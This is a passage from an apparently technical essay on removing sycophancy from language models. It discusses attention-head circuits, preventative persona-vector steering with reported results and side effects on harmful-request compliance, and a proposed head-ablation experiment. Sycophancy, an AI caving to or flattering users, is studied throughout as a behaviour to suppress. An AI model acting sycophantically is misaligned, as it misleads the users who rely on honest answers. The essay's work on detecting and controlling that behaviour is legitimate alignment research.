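In four of these five rows, the attention circuits changed more than the perceptron circuits. Chen, Chen and colleagues explain this by saying that multi-layer perceptrons have far more weights and store facts that are harder to shift, whereas attention heads hold skills in fewer weights that training can easily reassign. They did not test this explanation separately. The two columns may also not be strictly comparable, because the formula is a sum and the scaling they describe does not correct for the number of connections. A model of this design has 4,096 attention matrices (four for each of 32 heads in 32 layers) but only 64 perceptron matrices. Comparing the rows is safer. In both kinds of component, circuits for the two pattern tasks changed more than circuits for the two factual tasks.

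Training the model on 500 examples it already got right still shifted the circuits for all three tasks tested.

This movement reduces the value of choosing in advance which components to train. Before training, the team located the 800 components that mattered most for a task, then fine-tuned only those. They compared this with training 800 random components and with training the whole model. On arithmetic, both restricted versions did better than full training, with no substantial difference between them. Across sets of 500 to 4,000 components, accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 for located sets and from 0.72 to 0.75 for random ones. The team reports that locating components helped at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but a set of that size includes nearly 80% of the total.

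The results improved when the researchers fine-tuned the model once, found the circuit in the fine-tuned version, then returned to the original model and trained only that circuit's components. A developer rarely knows the circuit in advance, because finding it this way requires completing the training first.

A developer might find the attention heads behind sycophancy in one version of an assistant, train the next version and silence the same heads. If training has moved the behaviour to other heads, the cut removes components that no longer matter. Caving to a user's stated opinion seems likely to have this problem, because it depends on attention heads. But the direct evidence on sycophancy suggests that a list of heads goes out of date more slowly than one would expect from *Navigating by Old Maps*. The eight heads found in Llama's chat version still accounted for much of the caving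 in models tuned separately from the same base, though for less of it after tuning on computer code. An old list can therefore be partly right, and a developer has to check it after each round of training.

These findings weaken the last step of the superficial argument, that a developer can remove the behaviour permanently, because a cut may work for only one version of a model. They are compatible with a common pathway, but that pathway could be specific to one version. They do not show that caving would return after a cut, because the team cut nothing and did not train on any signal that favours agreement. The match between located and random components fits the third view and resembles the truthfulness result with random heads in Alpaca.

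### Supplying the direction during training

Developers can also intervene on a direction during training. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others proposed persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. Subtracting a trait's vector while a finished model runs suppresses the trait. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Lambert explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to shift along that direction to fit the data.

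A small calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a model starts with a logit of 0 for agreeing and trains on examples in which the assistant always agrees. The training pushes the logit up by 1 − P, where P is the probability of agreeing, and we assume each step adds exactly that amount.

| Training | Logit learned after three steps | P(agree) once any added vector is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 1.17 | 76% |
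| 3 added to the logit during training | 0.14 | 53% |

With the addition, the model already agrees 95% of the time during training, so it learns almost nothing from the examples. Cutting the pathway instead increases the push to learn agreement some other way, as in the example of the ten cues.

Preventative steering can test the common-pathway view. If sycophantic training acts mainly by pushing activations along one direction, supplying that direction during training should satisfy the training signal, and the model should show little sycophancy once the developer stops supplying it. If training also pushes the behaviour through many other routes, the model will still learn those.

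Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tried it on three open models. They fine-tuned each on data that displays a trait, either sycophancy or hallucination, and scored how strongly the model's answers expressed it. The original models scored between 4% and 34%, and fine-tuning without steering raised this to between 89% and 100%. When the team supplied the sycophancy vector at strength 3, the highest they tried, and then removed it, the scores for sycophancy were:

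| Model | Sycophancy after preventative steering |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% |

In Llama, supplying one direction at one layer during training prevented the model from learning most of the trait. The larger 14B Qwen model still learned about three quarters of it. Training may have used other routes, the vector may have been too weak, or the layer may have been a poor choice, since the team had not tested layers on this model and scaled the position from the 7B model. Each figure comes from a single run.

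The experiment also had no comparison with a random vector of the same size. Adding any large vector during fine-tuning might interfere with learning. The vector did not simply break the models, since their answers stayed coherent and MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 points across the strengths tested. But without the comparison, we can't tell whether the models learned less sycophancy because of the vector's particular direction.

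Tang and colleagues were mainly interested in side effects on refusals, which the sycophancy vector evidently affects. As they increased the vector's strength in Llama, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while unsafe compliance on another fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the 14B model, unsafe compliance on the second benchmark rose from 42% to 59%.

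The Llama result is the best evidence in this group for a common pathway during learning, because satisfying the training signal at one place kept most of the trait out of the weights. It also mildly supports the superficial view, on which a learned trait should lie along a simple direction. The Qwen results weaken the case for both. The third view is less affected, because the vector's success would show that training tends to move activations along that direction, but not which weights move them. All three results come from data chosen to teach sycophancy, which is a much stronger and narrower signal than a normal mixture of demonstrations and preference ratings.

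### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have cut a sycophancy pathway in a language model, resumed ordinary preference training with the cut in place, and checked whether caving came back. *Shaping & Monitoring* came closest by penalizing reliance on a sycophancy direction during preference training, after which sycophancy did not rise. But the penalty left the heads working, and the experiment did not compare training signals with and without a preference for agreement.

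Testing whether further training restores sycophancy after a cut requires care, because ordinary preference training often does little to increase sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, it raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. If sycophancy stayed low after a cut in one of the other five cases, that would not be evidence that the cut had worked. The experimenter first has to find a combination of model and data that makes an intact copy more sycophantic.

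OLMo 3 7B is a reasonable candidate because its developers publish the data and the model at every stage. On the three tests in that study, its sycophancy rose by 2 to 4 points during preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, which starts from the same model after supervised fine-tuning, reports that sycophancy emerges during this stage. Testing needs about 2,400 questions per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point change from a rate near 60% at the usual significance threshold, before allowing for differences between training runs.

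The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Find the heads that carry caving in the model after supervised fine-tuning, and check on new questions that replacing their outputs with averages stops most of it.
2. Make three copies. Leave one intact, cut the caving heads in another, and cut an equal number of random heads in the last. Keep each cut in place throughout training.
3. Train every copy twice from the same starting point, once on the ordinary preference data and once on a neutral version of it, with several random seeds.
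4. Measure caving, plain accuracy and the use of correct hints at regular intervals.
5. Search again for the heads that carry caving, then restore the original heads and measure once more.

The neutral version is the hardest part. Deleting suspicious examples is unlikely to be enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports that removing up to 60,000 examples picked out by a probe had only weak effects on sycophancy, although the same method worked for other behaviours. Training on the preferred answers alone would weaken the sycophancy signal without removing it. In the same study, this produced less than half the increase in sycophancy that preference training did, whereas six methods that contrast a preferred answer with a rejected one all matched or exceeded that increase. Choosing the preferred answer in each pair at random would be cleaner. It keeps the prompts and texts the same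 and removes any systematic reward for agreement, but it also removes everything else the preferences teach.

| Caving in the copy with its caving heads cut | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Stays low on ordinary data while the intact copy becomes more sycophantic | The cut holds under this training, as the superficial view predicts |
| Returns on ordinary data but not on neutral data | The signal favours agreement and has found another route, as the common-pathway view predicts |
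| Returns on both | Training restores caving without any reward for agreement, perhaps as a by-product of learning to answer users |
| Returns, and exceeds the intact copy's rate once the heads are restored | The weights have compensated for the cut, as in the worked example |

The third view affects how to interpret the new search for heads, but it doesn't predict whether caving returns. If caving came back through different heads, the model would not have needed the original ones to cave, even if cutting them had completely stopped the behaviour at first. If it came back and no small set of heads could switch it off, the behaviour would have become harder to control than it was before the cut.
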